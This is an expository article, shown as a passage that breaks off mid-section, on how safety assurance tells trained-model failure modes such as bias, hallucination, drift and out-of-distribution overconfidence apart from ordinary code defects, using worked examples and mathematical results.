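# Telling AI failure modes apart from code defects in safety assurance

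## What a code defect is and what an AI failure mode is

Safety assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that the risk of a system, such as a flight control or a medical device, is acceptable. For most of the history of computing, software assurance has largely meant looking for code defects, which are mistakes in source code, configuration or compiled software that somebody can locate and correct. A trained model, however, can reject a qualified applicant or invent a diagnosis while all the surrounding code runs as written. This is a model failure. AI failure modes are the patterns that model failures commonly fall into, such as bias, hallucination, drift and overconfidence about unfamiliar inputs.

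An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe it as a hierarchy. A top claim, such as that a train's doors stay shut while it moves, rests on smaller claims, and those on still smaller ones or on evidence such as test results and measurements. For conventional software, one of the claims that the others depend on is that the critical code contains no faults that matter. Whether anyone can make that claim about a trained model depends on what counts as a fault.

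### Fault, error and failure

The usual vocabulary comes from dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably trust a computer system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of the error.

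The chain can stop at any link. A fault that has not yet produced an error is dormant, and it becomes active when an input triggers it. An error can disappear harmlessly, for instance when the program overwrites a wrong value before using it. One component's failure can also start a new chain, because it acts as a fault for any component that relies on it.

Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by the system's function (what people intend it to do) rather than its written specification. A program can meet its specification and still fail, in which case the fault is in the specification. They admit that this makes failures "subjective and disputable", which is a minor problem for a database but a much bigger one for a model that ranks job applicants.

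Sources define "error" and "fault" differently. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows the international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, where an error can be either a bad system state or a human action with an incorrect result, and a fault is how an error shows up in software. A glossary from Squoring lists further senses of "error" from the same standard, including an incorrect result and the difference between a computed value and the true one. In *Errors, Defects, and Failures*, a page of training material for software testers, a person makes an error, the error puts a defect into the code, and the defect may cause a failure. Testers therefore place the error before the fault, while Avižienis and colleagues place it after. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out that many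 safety analysts build on the order used by Avižienis and colleagues, in which a code defect is a fault.

### A null pointer, from faulty line to regression test

A pointer holds the address of data in memory. A null pointer holds no address, and a program that tries to read data through it normally crashes. On 12 June 2025, such a defect took down a large part of Google Cloud. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from an affected customer, reproduces Google's incident report in full.

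On 29 May Google had added a feature to Service Control, the program that checks whether each incoming request is authorised and within its quota. The fault was that the new code did not properly handle a blank field in a policy record. Google rolled the release out region by region without incident because no existing policy used the new code path, and the fault lay dormant for two weeks. Then, at about 10:45 in the morning Pacific time, a policy change with unintended blank fields went into the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control read the blank fields, hit the null pointer and crashed repeatedly. In the terms of the chain, the blank record activated the fault, the null value in memory was the error, and the failure was the wave of error messages that customers received.

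A crash of this kind is unusually helpful to the people who have to fix it. The program typically raises an exception, a signal that normal execution cannot continue, and prints a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress with their files and line numbers. Google's engineers identified the root cause within 10 minutes, and within 40 they had finished rolling out a switch that turned the faulty path off. Google's report includes neither the trace nor the corrected code, so a toy version has to stand in for the rest of the repair:

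```
function over_limit(request, policy):
    return request.count > policy.quota.limit
```

If `policy.quota` is blank, the second line crashes because there is no quota to read `limit` from, and the stack trace ends at that line. An engineer can reproduce the crash every time by calling the function with a blank quota. The patch makes the function use a default limit and log a warning when the quota is blank. The engineer also writes a regression test, a short program that calls the function with a blank quota and checks that it returns the default answer. The test runs after every later change to the code, so it will catch this defect if it returns.

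The engineer could also easily tell what counted as wrong. A test oracle is whatever testers use to judge whether an output is right. Here the engineer could rely mostly on the crash, and on the specification of the default limit for the rest.

Many code defects are harder to reproduce or detect than a null pointer. Avižienis and colleagues separate solid faults, which engineers can activate at will, from elusive ones, which depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. They hold that most of the faults left in large, complex software are elusive. Google's outage exposed a weakness somewhat like this, which had gone unnoticed until a mass restart. Service Control lacked the randomised delays that would have spread out the restarting tasks, so they overloaded the database they all depended on, and recovery in one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Other code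 defects, called silent bugs, give wrong results with no crash or error message. A comparison that uses only the null pointer, one of the simplest cases, will therefore make code defects look easier to find and reproduce than they are.

### How a trained classifier goes wrong without a faulty line

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as "interview" and "don't interview". A programmer can write the sorting rules by hand, or developers can train the classifier on examples, each one an input paired with the answer they want. The examples then take the place of a specification, which Burton lists among the main new problems for assurance. This is hard to avoid, because nobody can write down the correct output for every possible photograph of a street. Burton notes that even "detect a pedestrian in the road" needs a good deal of refining to specify how far away the pedestrian can be,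 how much of the body can be hidden behind a parked car, and how many misses in a row would lead the vehicle to do something dangerous.

The model itself is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters, often millions or billions of them. A loss function gives each answer a penalty, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the average penalty small:

average loss = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

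Here n is the number of examples, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the wanted answer and f(xᵢ) is the model's answer. This procedure does not require every answer to be right. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, 100 of them from a small group of people, and each wrong answer adds one point to the total loss. One setting of the parameters gets 99 wrong in the large group and 30 in the small one, a total of 129. Another gets 60 wrong in each, a total of 120. The second setting has the lower average loss, so training favours it, and the resulting model does worse than a coin toss for the small group. The training code did what its programmers wrote it to do, so an engineer who looks for a faulty line will usually not find one.

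The chain of fault, error and failure still applies, but the first step is different. In Burton's version, limits in the training data or the model's design cause an insufficiency in the model, which car-safety engineers call a functional insufficiency. Certain inputs, called triggering conditions, expose the insufficiency and produce an erroneous output. If no later step catches that output, the system may act unsafely.

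Requirements change shape as well. Burton starts with a strict contract: for every input that meets the assumptions A, the output must satisfy the guarantee G. Since nobody can prove this for every input to a realistic system, he moves to a probability:

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ acceptance threshold

Each input counts toward a classifier's performance in proportion to how often it occurs in operation, though developers never know those proportions exactly. A classifier can therefore misread one photograph and still meet its requirement, whereas the regression test for a blank quota either passes or fails.

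People often describe failures of this kind as emergent. In this setting the word means that the wrong output comes from the combined effect of many parameters, the examples behind them and the input, with no single part that is wrong taken alone. It doesn't mean random. Khlaaf stresses that software failures are systematic, with causes in the design, and she describes the harms from machine-learning models as both systematic and emergent. (AI researchers also use "emergent" for abilities that appear as models grow larger, which is a different matter.)

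### Four failure modes

Bias is a systematic difference in a model's outputs or error rates between groups of people that the task does not justify. Suppose a company trains a model on ten years of its recruiters' decisions, and those recruiters marked down anyone who had taken a few years off to raise children. The model recommends against such applicants, most of them women, including those who would do the job well. The bias arises because the model accurately reproduces the recruiters' decisions. Khlaaf shows that safety engineers can grade such bias like any other hazard. Her sample entry for a language model with biased output rates the severity as critical and the likelihood as between one in a thousand and one in ten.

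Hallucination is plausible generated content that is false or unsupported by its stated source. For example, a doctor might give a language model a patient's notes and ask for a likely diagnosis. The model answers that the patient has a blood clot in the lung, "as the CT scan confirms", but the notes contain no CT scan. Language models generate likely text, and in medical writing a sentence about a scan is likely to follow those symptoms.

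Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in their relation to the right answers, that makes the model's earlier test results unreliable. For example, suppose a bank built its fraud model when its customers rarely bought anything from foreign websites, so a foreign purchase was a decent sign of a stolen card. A few years later, foreign purchases are common (the inputs have changed) and mostly honest (their relation to fraud has changed), but the model still blocks them, although nobody has changed its code or parameters.

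Out-of-distribution overconfidence occurs when a model is overconfident about an input unlike the data on which developers trained and tested it. A model is overconfident when its stated probabilities of being right exceed the actual share of right answers. If a model is well calibrated, Burton explains, about 80% of its detections with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Suppose a skin-image classifier can answer "harmless mole" or "melanoma", with no option for "neither", and a patient uploads a photograph of a burn. Many classifiers turn raw scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which forces the probabilities to add up to one. Raw scores of 8 for "harmless mole" and 2 for "melanoma" become e⁸/(e⁸ + e²), or 99.75%, and 0.25%, so the patient reads "harmless mole, 99.75%".

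Set beside the null pointer, the four cases look like this:

| | Where the cause lies | Does it repeat? | Test oracle | What reveals it | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null pointer | A line with no check for a blank value | Yes, with the same input | The crash, then the specification | Exception and stack trace | Patch and regression test |
| Biased hiring score | Past decisions in the training data | Yes, but the pattern shows only across many applicants | An agreed standard of "qualified" | Comparing outcomes between groups | Better examples or a different training goal, then retraining |
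| Hallucinated diagnosis | Parameters fitted to produce likely text | Not always, since many systems choose words partly at random | The patient's notes, or a clinician | Someone checks the answer against the notes | Retraining and output checks, which lower the rate |
| Drifted fraud model | A change in the world after training | Yes, and more often as the change continues | Later confirmation of which payments were fraud | Monitoring inputs and accuracy over time | Retraining on recent data |
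| Overconfident skin classifier | No similar training images, no "neither" answer | Yes, with the same image | A person who can see that it is a burn | A detector for unfamiliar inputs | Withholding the answer, or wider training data |

Repeatability is a poor way to tell AI failure modes from code defects. A fixed classifier normally gives the same wrong answer to the same image as reliably as a null pointer dereference crashes a program, while an elusive code defect may not reappear for months. A model's behaviour on similar inputs is hard to predict. The textbook chapter *Safety*, from a Carnegie Mellon course on machine learning, gives the example of a model that recognises a stop sign until someone rotates the picture slightly. An engineer who reproduces one failure therefore learns rather little about how far the problem extends.

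The test oracle seems to me-free judgement the widest gap.

*[Correction: the garbled sentence just above should read "The widest gap is in the test oracle."]*

According to the Carnegie Mellon chapter, models have no meaningful functional specification, and developers may be unable to say what correctness means. A clinician can check a diagnosis against the notes, but two experienced recruiters can disagree about who is qualified, and the tester then has no oracle until someone settles the question.

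Model failures are also harder to detect. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a halt, where service stops, from a content failure, where service continues with wrong information. They call a failure unsignalled if the user gets no warning. All four model failures are normally unsignalled content failures, in which the wrong answer arrives on time and in the right format.

A patch for a code defect changes a few lines whose effects an engineer can trace. Retraining a model can change every parameter at once, so it may help one group of applicants and hurt another. Passing a test afterwards is evidence mainly about inputs like those tested. Developers therefore often leave the model unchanged and add checks around it. Burton's examples include suppressing outputs for unfamiliar inputs and running redundant calculations.

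### Shared symptoms and faulty data

A code defect can produce the same symptoms as a model failure. *Safety* describes a delivery robot that drives too fast and doesn't recognise pedestrians. The cause may be a wrong prediction by the pedestrian model, a bug in the speed controller, or broken brakes. If a script misreads European dates, foreign applicants appear to have career gaps they never had, and the result looks like bias. If a programmer switches payment amounts from dollars to cents, the fraud model's accuracy collapses in a way that looks like drift. Neither mistake necessarily produces a stack trace. The proper repair is one line of code, and retraining might hide the mistake instead.

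Data faults fit neither class. Suppose a clerk labels 300 melanoma photographs "harmless mole". An engineer can find and correct those labels, much as with a code defect, but no code is wrong, and the corrections have no effect until somebody retrains the model. The blank fields in Google's policy record were also a data fault, but in input data. They brought down the service only because the code lacked a check, which had done no harm until the blank fields arrived. Avižienis and colleagues observe that investigations often trace a failure to several coexisting faults, so it makes more sense to classify each cause of an incident than the incident as a whole.

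### Is every failure a defect?

Some people would drop the distinction and call anything that fails its user's needs a defect, and they have a reasonable case. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) defines a defect as an imperfection in a work product where it does not meet its requirements or specifications. A trained model is a work product, so if it was required to shortlist qualified people and rejects them, it has a defect under this definition, whatever the cause. Under the broad meaning, a vendor also can't dismiss a harmful output on the grounds that the code is fine.

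Safety assurance has to sort problems by cause, because the cause determines the test and the repair. The engineering body IEEE treated "anomaly" as a synonym for error, fault, failure, defect, bug and several other words in the 1993 edition of its standard for classifying software problems. IEEE (2010) separated the terms in the 2009 edition, arguing that such a broad word hinders precise communication and noting that causal analysis depends on classification. This argument was about ordinary software, but it also applies to AI. Burton finds that the established methods for catching pointer errors and divisions by zero still suit the software that trains and runs a model, but are poorly suited to insufficiencies in the model itself.

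Bloomfield and Rushby's arithmetic shows how much this distinction can matter. A catastrophic failure in an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot establish that, because n hours without a failure give only about even odds of another n, and a billion hours is roughly 115,000 years. Engineers therefore also rely on prior confidence that the software contains no faults. If that confidence is 95%, n failure-free hours make another 10n likely. But it comes from near-complete understanding of how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. A team that logs a model failure as another defect, retrains the model and closes the ticket therefore cannot justify the same confidence.

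The reply seems the stronger position for assurance, though a team can still say "defect" in conversation as long as its records also give the cause. The user's needs are also an unreliable measure of safety. Khlaaf argues that safety engineers must look for harm to others even when a system does what its makers intended. For example, the user of a hiring model is the employer, who may be happy with the shortlist even if a qualified applicant, who isn't a user, never got an interview.

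## Mathematical results on failures that need no code defect

Several common failure modes can be shown mathematically to occur even when nobody has made a mistake in the code or data. Experiments have trouble showing this because no team can be certain that its code and data are clean, so any model failure might come from an undiscovered mistake, such as a bad label or a misconfigured training run. A mathematician can assume that there are no such mistakes and work out whether failures still follow. Each result also depends on other assumptions, which matter more than the algebra.

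### Why a language model invents birthdays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source language model, for the birthday of their first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

The explanation builds on a bound from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024). The bound applies only to base models, which are models fresh from pretraining on a very large body of text, and only to arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Examples include a person's birthday and what they had for lunch last Tuesday. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is not arbitrary, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers.

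Any finite body of text leaves out some arbitrary facts, such as some people's birthdays. Statisticians estimate how much is missing by dividing the number of items that appear exactly once by the size of the sample, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If one mention of a birthday is removed at random from the training text, the remaining text lacks that person's birthday exactly when the removed mention was the only one. The share of single mentions therefore estimates the chance that the next mention, from outside the training text, will concern a birthday that the training text doesn't contain.

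Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate:

singleton rate = (number of questions the training data answer exactly once) / N

Here N is the number of training examples, and "I don't know" doesn't count as an answer. Suppose the data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Einstein and a few dozen other famous people account for 800 of them, and another 200 people have their birthday stated once each, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%.

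Pretraining pushes a model toward calibration, which means giving each kind of text about the probability with which it occurs. A well-fitted model therefore puts about 20% of its probability on birthdays it has never seen. But it cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to wrong dates. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in training, we should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

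The exact theorem has some correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays) and δ measures miscalibration. For a perfectly calibrated model and a singleton rate of 20%, a million training examples guarantee an error rate of only 7.7%, while a billion guarantee 18.9%. The "about 20%" is therefore a claim about very large data sets. The bound leaves little room for improvement, since Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate hardly exceeds the singleton rate.

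They derive all this from a more general comparison between writing text and judging it. Take a half-and-half mixture of true statements and random false ones, and sort it by a crude rule: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is now the total number of possible false statements. If |V| is the number of valid ones, then

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the mixture that the rule sorts wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

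A numerical example shows how the proof works. Suppose the rule accepts 10% of the false statements. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than 10% of its output. Suppose the rule also rejects true statements that make up 30% of real text. A calibrated model then puts about 30% of its output on statements the rule rejects. The true statements among these have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, which is tiny, so nearly all of the 30% is also false. The model's error rate is therefore about 40%, twice the rule's 20% error rate on the mixture.

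Errors can come from a model design that doesn't suit the task, as well as from missing facts. A trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two, uses only "out of" to continue both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". It makes the same prediction for both, although one should end in "her mind" and the other in "his mind", so it errs at least half the time on this pair however much text it was trained on. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as 2 or 3 in ten trials, when the word has one. It receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K), while DeepSeek-R1, a related model that spells the word out first, counts correctly.

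### What the bound assumes

Some of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions favor the model. They assume that every training document is true, that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, and that each contains at most one arbitrary fact. Messier data would probably lead to more errors.

Other assumptions do real work in the proof. False statements must vastly outnumber true ones. After training, no unseen statement may look likelier than another to be true (an assumption called "regular facts"), and none may have a higher expected frequency ("regular probabilities"). Someone who eats the same lunch every day breaks these conditions, because a model can learn the habit. Under them, the original bound at 99% confidence is

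hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts/falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of documents. For lunches the third term is negligible, since there are endless combinations of people, dishes, places and days. For birthdays it is 300/364, or 0.82, which wipes out a singleton rate of 20% completely. The 2025 theorem replaces that term with 2/364, so the birthday example really rests on the later paper.

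Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examined what happens to the original bound without regular probabilities. The correction term then grows with the amount of training data, and the bound becomes vacuous (it guarantees only a rate of at least zero) once

n > |U|/K − 1

where |U| is the number of statements absent from the training data and K is the largest number of facts the world can contain. With a million unseen statements for every fact, the guarantee is gone by about a million documents, which is small by the standards of modern training. A hopeful reader might conclude that enough data would make hallucination disappear.

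Das and Srivastava prove that it wouldn't. They define the innovation rate as the share of a model's output that doesn't occur in its training data. With a probability of at least 1 − q,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(q|U|))

At a million unseen statements per fact and q = 0.01, at least 99.99% of the new output is false, and this bound doesn't depend on n. However, converting it into a bound based on missing facts requires dividing by K + 1. If the world contains a million facts and 20% of them (weighted by frequency) are missing, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate is at most 0.00002%. The converted bound shows that hallucination occurs but is useless for estimating how much.

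In this framework, a fact is any statement the source of the training data could produce. For a model trained on samples from Wikipedia, any sentence absent from Wikipedia is therefore a hallucination, even if it is true. To test a looser definition, Das and Srivastava fitted simple word-sequence models to 2,350 customer reviews and had people and four language models judge whether each output could be a review. The innovation rate closely tracked the rate of rejected outputs, but they consider it unclear whether this result applies to modern language models. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), Miao and Kearns ran simulations in which they varied how much of the training data was novel, and hallucination changed as Kalai and Vempala had predicted.

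None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product, and Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their title that way. They also see no statistical reason for a model to invent article titles, since real titles usually appear many times in the training data. A program that consults a fixed list of questions and answers, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. It imitates human text poorly, so it is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. Post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a base model into an assistant, reduces falsehoods but also loses some calibration. The theorem therefore can't explain why assistants still hallucinate after developers try to prevent it.

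### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

How developers score their models is part of the answer. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance.

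The remedy they propose is an old one from school exams. Wrong answers cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the examiner wants, and "I don't know" costs nothing. An answer then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points, and the random birthday now loses 2.99 points on average. They would also print the penalty in the question, so that one model can adapt to different stakes.

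Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with models from four companies. They compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers under a safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under the usual scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer judging by accuracy would have rejected it. With the penalty for a mistake stated in the question, the safeguard scored better for every model at every penalty. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models had negative totals without the safeguard and would have scored higher by never answering.

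The experiment shows what the scoring favours, but not how much of the hallucination in today's assistants comes from scoring. Measuring that would require training comparable models under both scoring systems. The algebra alone establishes that a bug-free grading program can select the less reliable model. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the nearest thing to a fault is in the specification, because the developers wanted reliable answers but asked for correct ones.

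### Confidence far from the training data

The skin classifier in the previous section gave "harmless mole" 99.75% for a photograph of a burn. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of neural networks is bound to do something like this. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a small component that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The proof has four steps:

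1. While no unit switches between zero and positive, the network is a linear formula, in which each class score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The switching points therefore divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided, convex regions, each with its own formula.
2. Take an input x and multiply it by an ever larger number a, which moves it outwards along a straight line. A line that leaves a convex region can't re-enter it, and there are only finitely many regions, so beyond some distance the line stays in one region for good.
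3. In that region, the score of class k is a × (vₖ · x) + cₖ, where vₖ holds the weights for that class. Unless two classes tie, one of them has the largest vₖ · x, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to a.
4. Softmax turns a steadily growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

If the scores of two classes differ by 2a at distance a, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−2a)), which is 0.88 at a = 1, 0.982 at a = 2 and 0.9975 at a = 3. The training data determine the direction and speed of this increase, but no ordinary training data prevent it. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical weights in the outer region, and it holds for almost every direction.

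Common corrections don't help. Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant to make a network less confident. If the constant is 10, the example reaches a confidence of 0.9975 at a = 30 instead of a = 3. Withholding answers when confidence is low also fails, because confidence at these inputs is high.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because a pixel's brightness has to lie between 0 and 1, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. To test whether the effect still occurs within these limits, they took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until each network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. They then forced the pixels back into the valid range, and at least 98.7% of the images still received a confidence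 above 95%. The effect evidently occurs for valid images too, though images deliberately altered to produce high confidence are weak evidence about the photographs that patients upload.

There are provable remedies, and they change the model's formula. One is the radial basis function network, an older design in which each class score is a sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples. When an input is far from every training example, all of these functions are close to zero, so the scores are nearly equal and each of ten classes gets a probability of about 10%. Hein and colleagues calculate how far away an input must be for this to hold.

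Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, keep the ReLU network and add two estimates of how common an input is, d_in among the training images and d_out among images in general. With M classes and equal weight on the two sources, the final probability of a class is

(network's probability × d_in + (1/M) × d_out) / (d_in + d_out)

Suppose the network gives "harmless mole" 99.75%, but the image is a thousand times more likely as a general image than as a skin image. With two classes, the patient sees a confidence of 50.05%. Both density estimates are sums of bell curves, and the curves for general images are wider, so the general-image estimate, d_out, always dominates far enough from the training data. Meinke and Hein derive two results that no finite number of test images could establish: how far is far enough, and an upper limit on confidence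 for every input within a given radius of a chosen point.

The guarantee depends on how well distance is measured. A picture of a burn is still a picture of skin, so it may lie well inside the zone where the network's own confidence counts. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low confidence on noise. This reduced confidence in many tests but provided no guarantee. For the network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred categories, the factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence stayed at 9.9.

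This failure is better described as a functional insufficiency, in Burton's sense, than as a code defect, with an unfamiliar input as the triggering condition. An engineer can point to the line that selects ReLU and replace it, but that line does what its author meant it to do, and the same choice is harmless in a product that never receives unfamiliar inputs.

### Error rates that cannot all be equal

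A company that wants an unbiased hiring model might require that recommendations be equally reliable for every group, that qualified applicants have the same chance of a recommendation whatever their group, and that the same be true among unqualified applicants. In general, no imperfect model can satisfy all three requirements.

Call the share of recommended applicants who are qualified the positive predictive value (PPV). The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified applicants whom the model recommends, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants whom it recommends, and p is the base rate, the share of the group that is qualified. Among n applicants there are n × p × TPR correct recommendations. By the definition of PPV, each correct recommendation comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong recommendations by the n × (1 − p) unqualified applicants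 gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If PPV and TPR are equal across groups and p is not, FPR has to differ. Suppose two groups send 2,000 applicants each, and the model has a PPV of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.7 in both:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 1,000 | 400 |
| Qualified and recommended | 700 | 280 |
| Unqualified but recommended | 175 | 70 |
| Unqualified applicants | 1,000 | 1,600 |
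| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

An unqualified applicant from the first group is four times as likely to get an interview. This mistake benefits the applicant, but the same arithmetic applies to a model that flags people for a fraud investigation, where a mistake would harm the person flagged.

The company can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up equal PPV or equal TPR. To raise the second group's rate to 17.5% at the same TPR, the model must recommend 280 unqualified applicants along with the 280 qualified ones, so only half of its recommendations for that group are correct. To lower the first group's rate to 4.4% at the same PPV, the model can recommend only 17.5% of that group's qualified applicants instead of 70%. The conflict goes away only if the base rates match or the model makes no false recommendations (or, trivially, no correct ones).

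The formula follows from counting, so it holds for every classifier, including one with a bug. An engineer therefore can't tell from unequal error rates whether a script is misreading dates. Unequal error rates also can't establish bias until someone has decided which of the three requirements matters most for the job. If "qualified" means that past recruiters approved of the person, a base rate of 20% may itself reflect the recruiters' prejudice, and a company that cites the formula to excuse a gap would be relying on a disputed base rate.

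### Three ways for the data to change

So far the world has stood still, and drift is what happens when it doesn't. Write p(x, y) for how often an input x occurs together with the right answer y. There are two ways to split it:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the input, and p(x | y) is the reverse.

In covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes but p(y | x), the distribution of labels given an input, stays the same. Suppose a bank's fraud model is wrong about 2% of domestic purchases and 20% of foreign ones, because its training data had few foreign examples. When foreign purchases are 5% of the total, the overall error rate is 2.9%. If that share grows to 40%, the error rate rises to 9.2%, even though the model's output for any given purchase is the same.

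In label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes rarer but looks the same in those who have it. Suppose a diagnostic model raises an alarm for 90% of sick patients (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm for 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). If 20% of 1,000 patients are sick, it raises 180 true alarms and 80 false ones, so 69% of alarms are true. If prevalence falls to 2%, it raises 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only 16% are true. Doctors would soon stop trusting the model, but a team that monitors only accuracy would notice nothing, because accuracy is 90% in both cases.

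If the team knows the new prevalence, it can correct this failure without retraining the model. The odds that an alarm is true used to be 180 to 80, or 2.25. Multiplying them by the new odds of disease (2/98) and dividing by the old odds (20/80) gives 0.18, or a probability of 16%. The model can then at least report an accurate probability with each alarm.

In concept drift, p(y | x) itself changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer, as with the foreign purchases that became mostly honest. (Label shift normally alters p(y | x) as well, because a given symptom points less strongly to a rare disease. Engineers tend to keep the term "concept drift" for cases where the underlying link has changed.)

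Concept drift limits what a monitor can detect from inputs alone. Suppose two banks' customers make identical purchases, but the foreign purchases are fraudulent at one bank and honest at the other. A monitor that records only inputs receives the same data at both, so no algorithm can tell the banks apart until somebody confirms which payments were fraudulent. An alarm from such a monitor is also ambiguous, because a coding mistake such as the switch from dollars to cents changes p(x) too.

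### What a clean test run can establish

A team can put an upper limit on its model's failure rate by testing it on many cases. Suppose the true failure rate is r and the team runs n independent tests. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 1 in 1,000 and n is 3,000, that chance is just under 5%. So if the team sees no failures in 3,000 tests, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, the 95% upper limit after n tests with no failures is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

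Test cases can easily lose their independence. For example, 3,000 frames from thirty videos are closer to thirty independent tests than to 3,000. Passing every test is also much weaker evidence once developers have used the same test cases to choose between versions of a model, so every major retraining needs new test cases.

The limit also applies only to the distribution the tests were drawn from. Suppose 2% of the 3,000 cases, or 60, involve foreign purchases. Zero failures in 60 tests are compatible with a 5% failure rate on such purchases. If foreign purchases later grow to 40% of the bank's business, the overall failure rate could be 2%, twenty times the limit calculated from the original tests.

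The rule of three applies equally to ordinary software, where very low failure rates are just as hard to demonstrate, as Bloomfield and Rushby's billion flight hours illustrate. But software engineers can usually also reason about inputs nobody has tested. An engineer who has read the patched quota function knows what it does with every blank quota. The nearest equivalent for a model is a proof like Meinke and Hein's, which covers whole regions of inputs but limits only the model's confidence and doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

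### What proofs cannot show

No proof can settle how often deployed systems fail. Applying the hallucination bound requires the singleton rate of the training data, and Das and Srivastava point out that these data are rarely available for commercial models. According to Kalai and Vempala, calibration in the required sense may be impractical to measure. A deployed assistant has also been through post-training and may look things up, so its actual rate of invented facts has to be measured experimentally. To get a failure rate from the ReLU theorem, one would need to know how often anyone submits an input from the overconfident region.

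A proof that assumes perfect code also cannot show whether the code a company runs has defects. Suppose a base model with a singleton rate of 20% gets 30% of birthdays wrong. The theorem accounts for roughly 20 percentage points. The other ten might come from errors in the training text, a poorly fitted model or a script that swaps days and months. Someone has to inspect the data and the program to find out which.

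## Studies of bug reports from machine-learning software

Many developers investigate software problems in public. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, anyone can report a problem with an open-source program by opening an issue. Other users try to reproduce the problem, a developer looks for the cause, and the issue may end with a link to the corrected code. Researchers have studied thousands of these records to learn how machine-learning software goes wrong.

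### How bug reports become data

The studies use nearly the same method. Researchers download closed issues that developers have marked as bugs, since closed issues are more likely to have a confirmed cause. They discard questions, feature requests and user mistakes. Then they read the rest and label each bug with a symptom (what the user saw) and a root cause (what was wrong in the program). Often they create the labels as they read, which is called open coding, and stop when new reports no longer need new labels.

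Labels of this kind are judgements, so two people usually label the same reports separately and then check how well they agree. Raw agreement is a flattering measure, because two people who both call most bugs crashes will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

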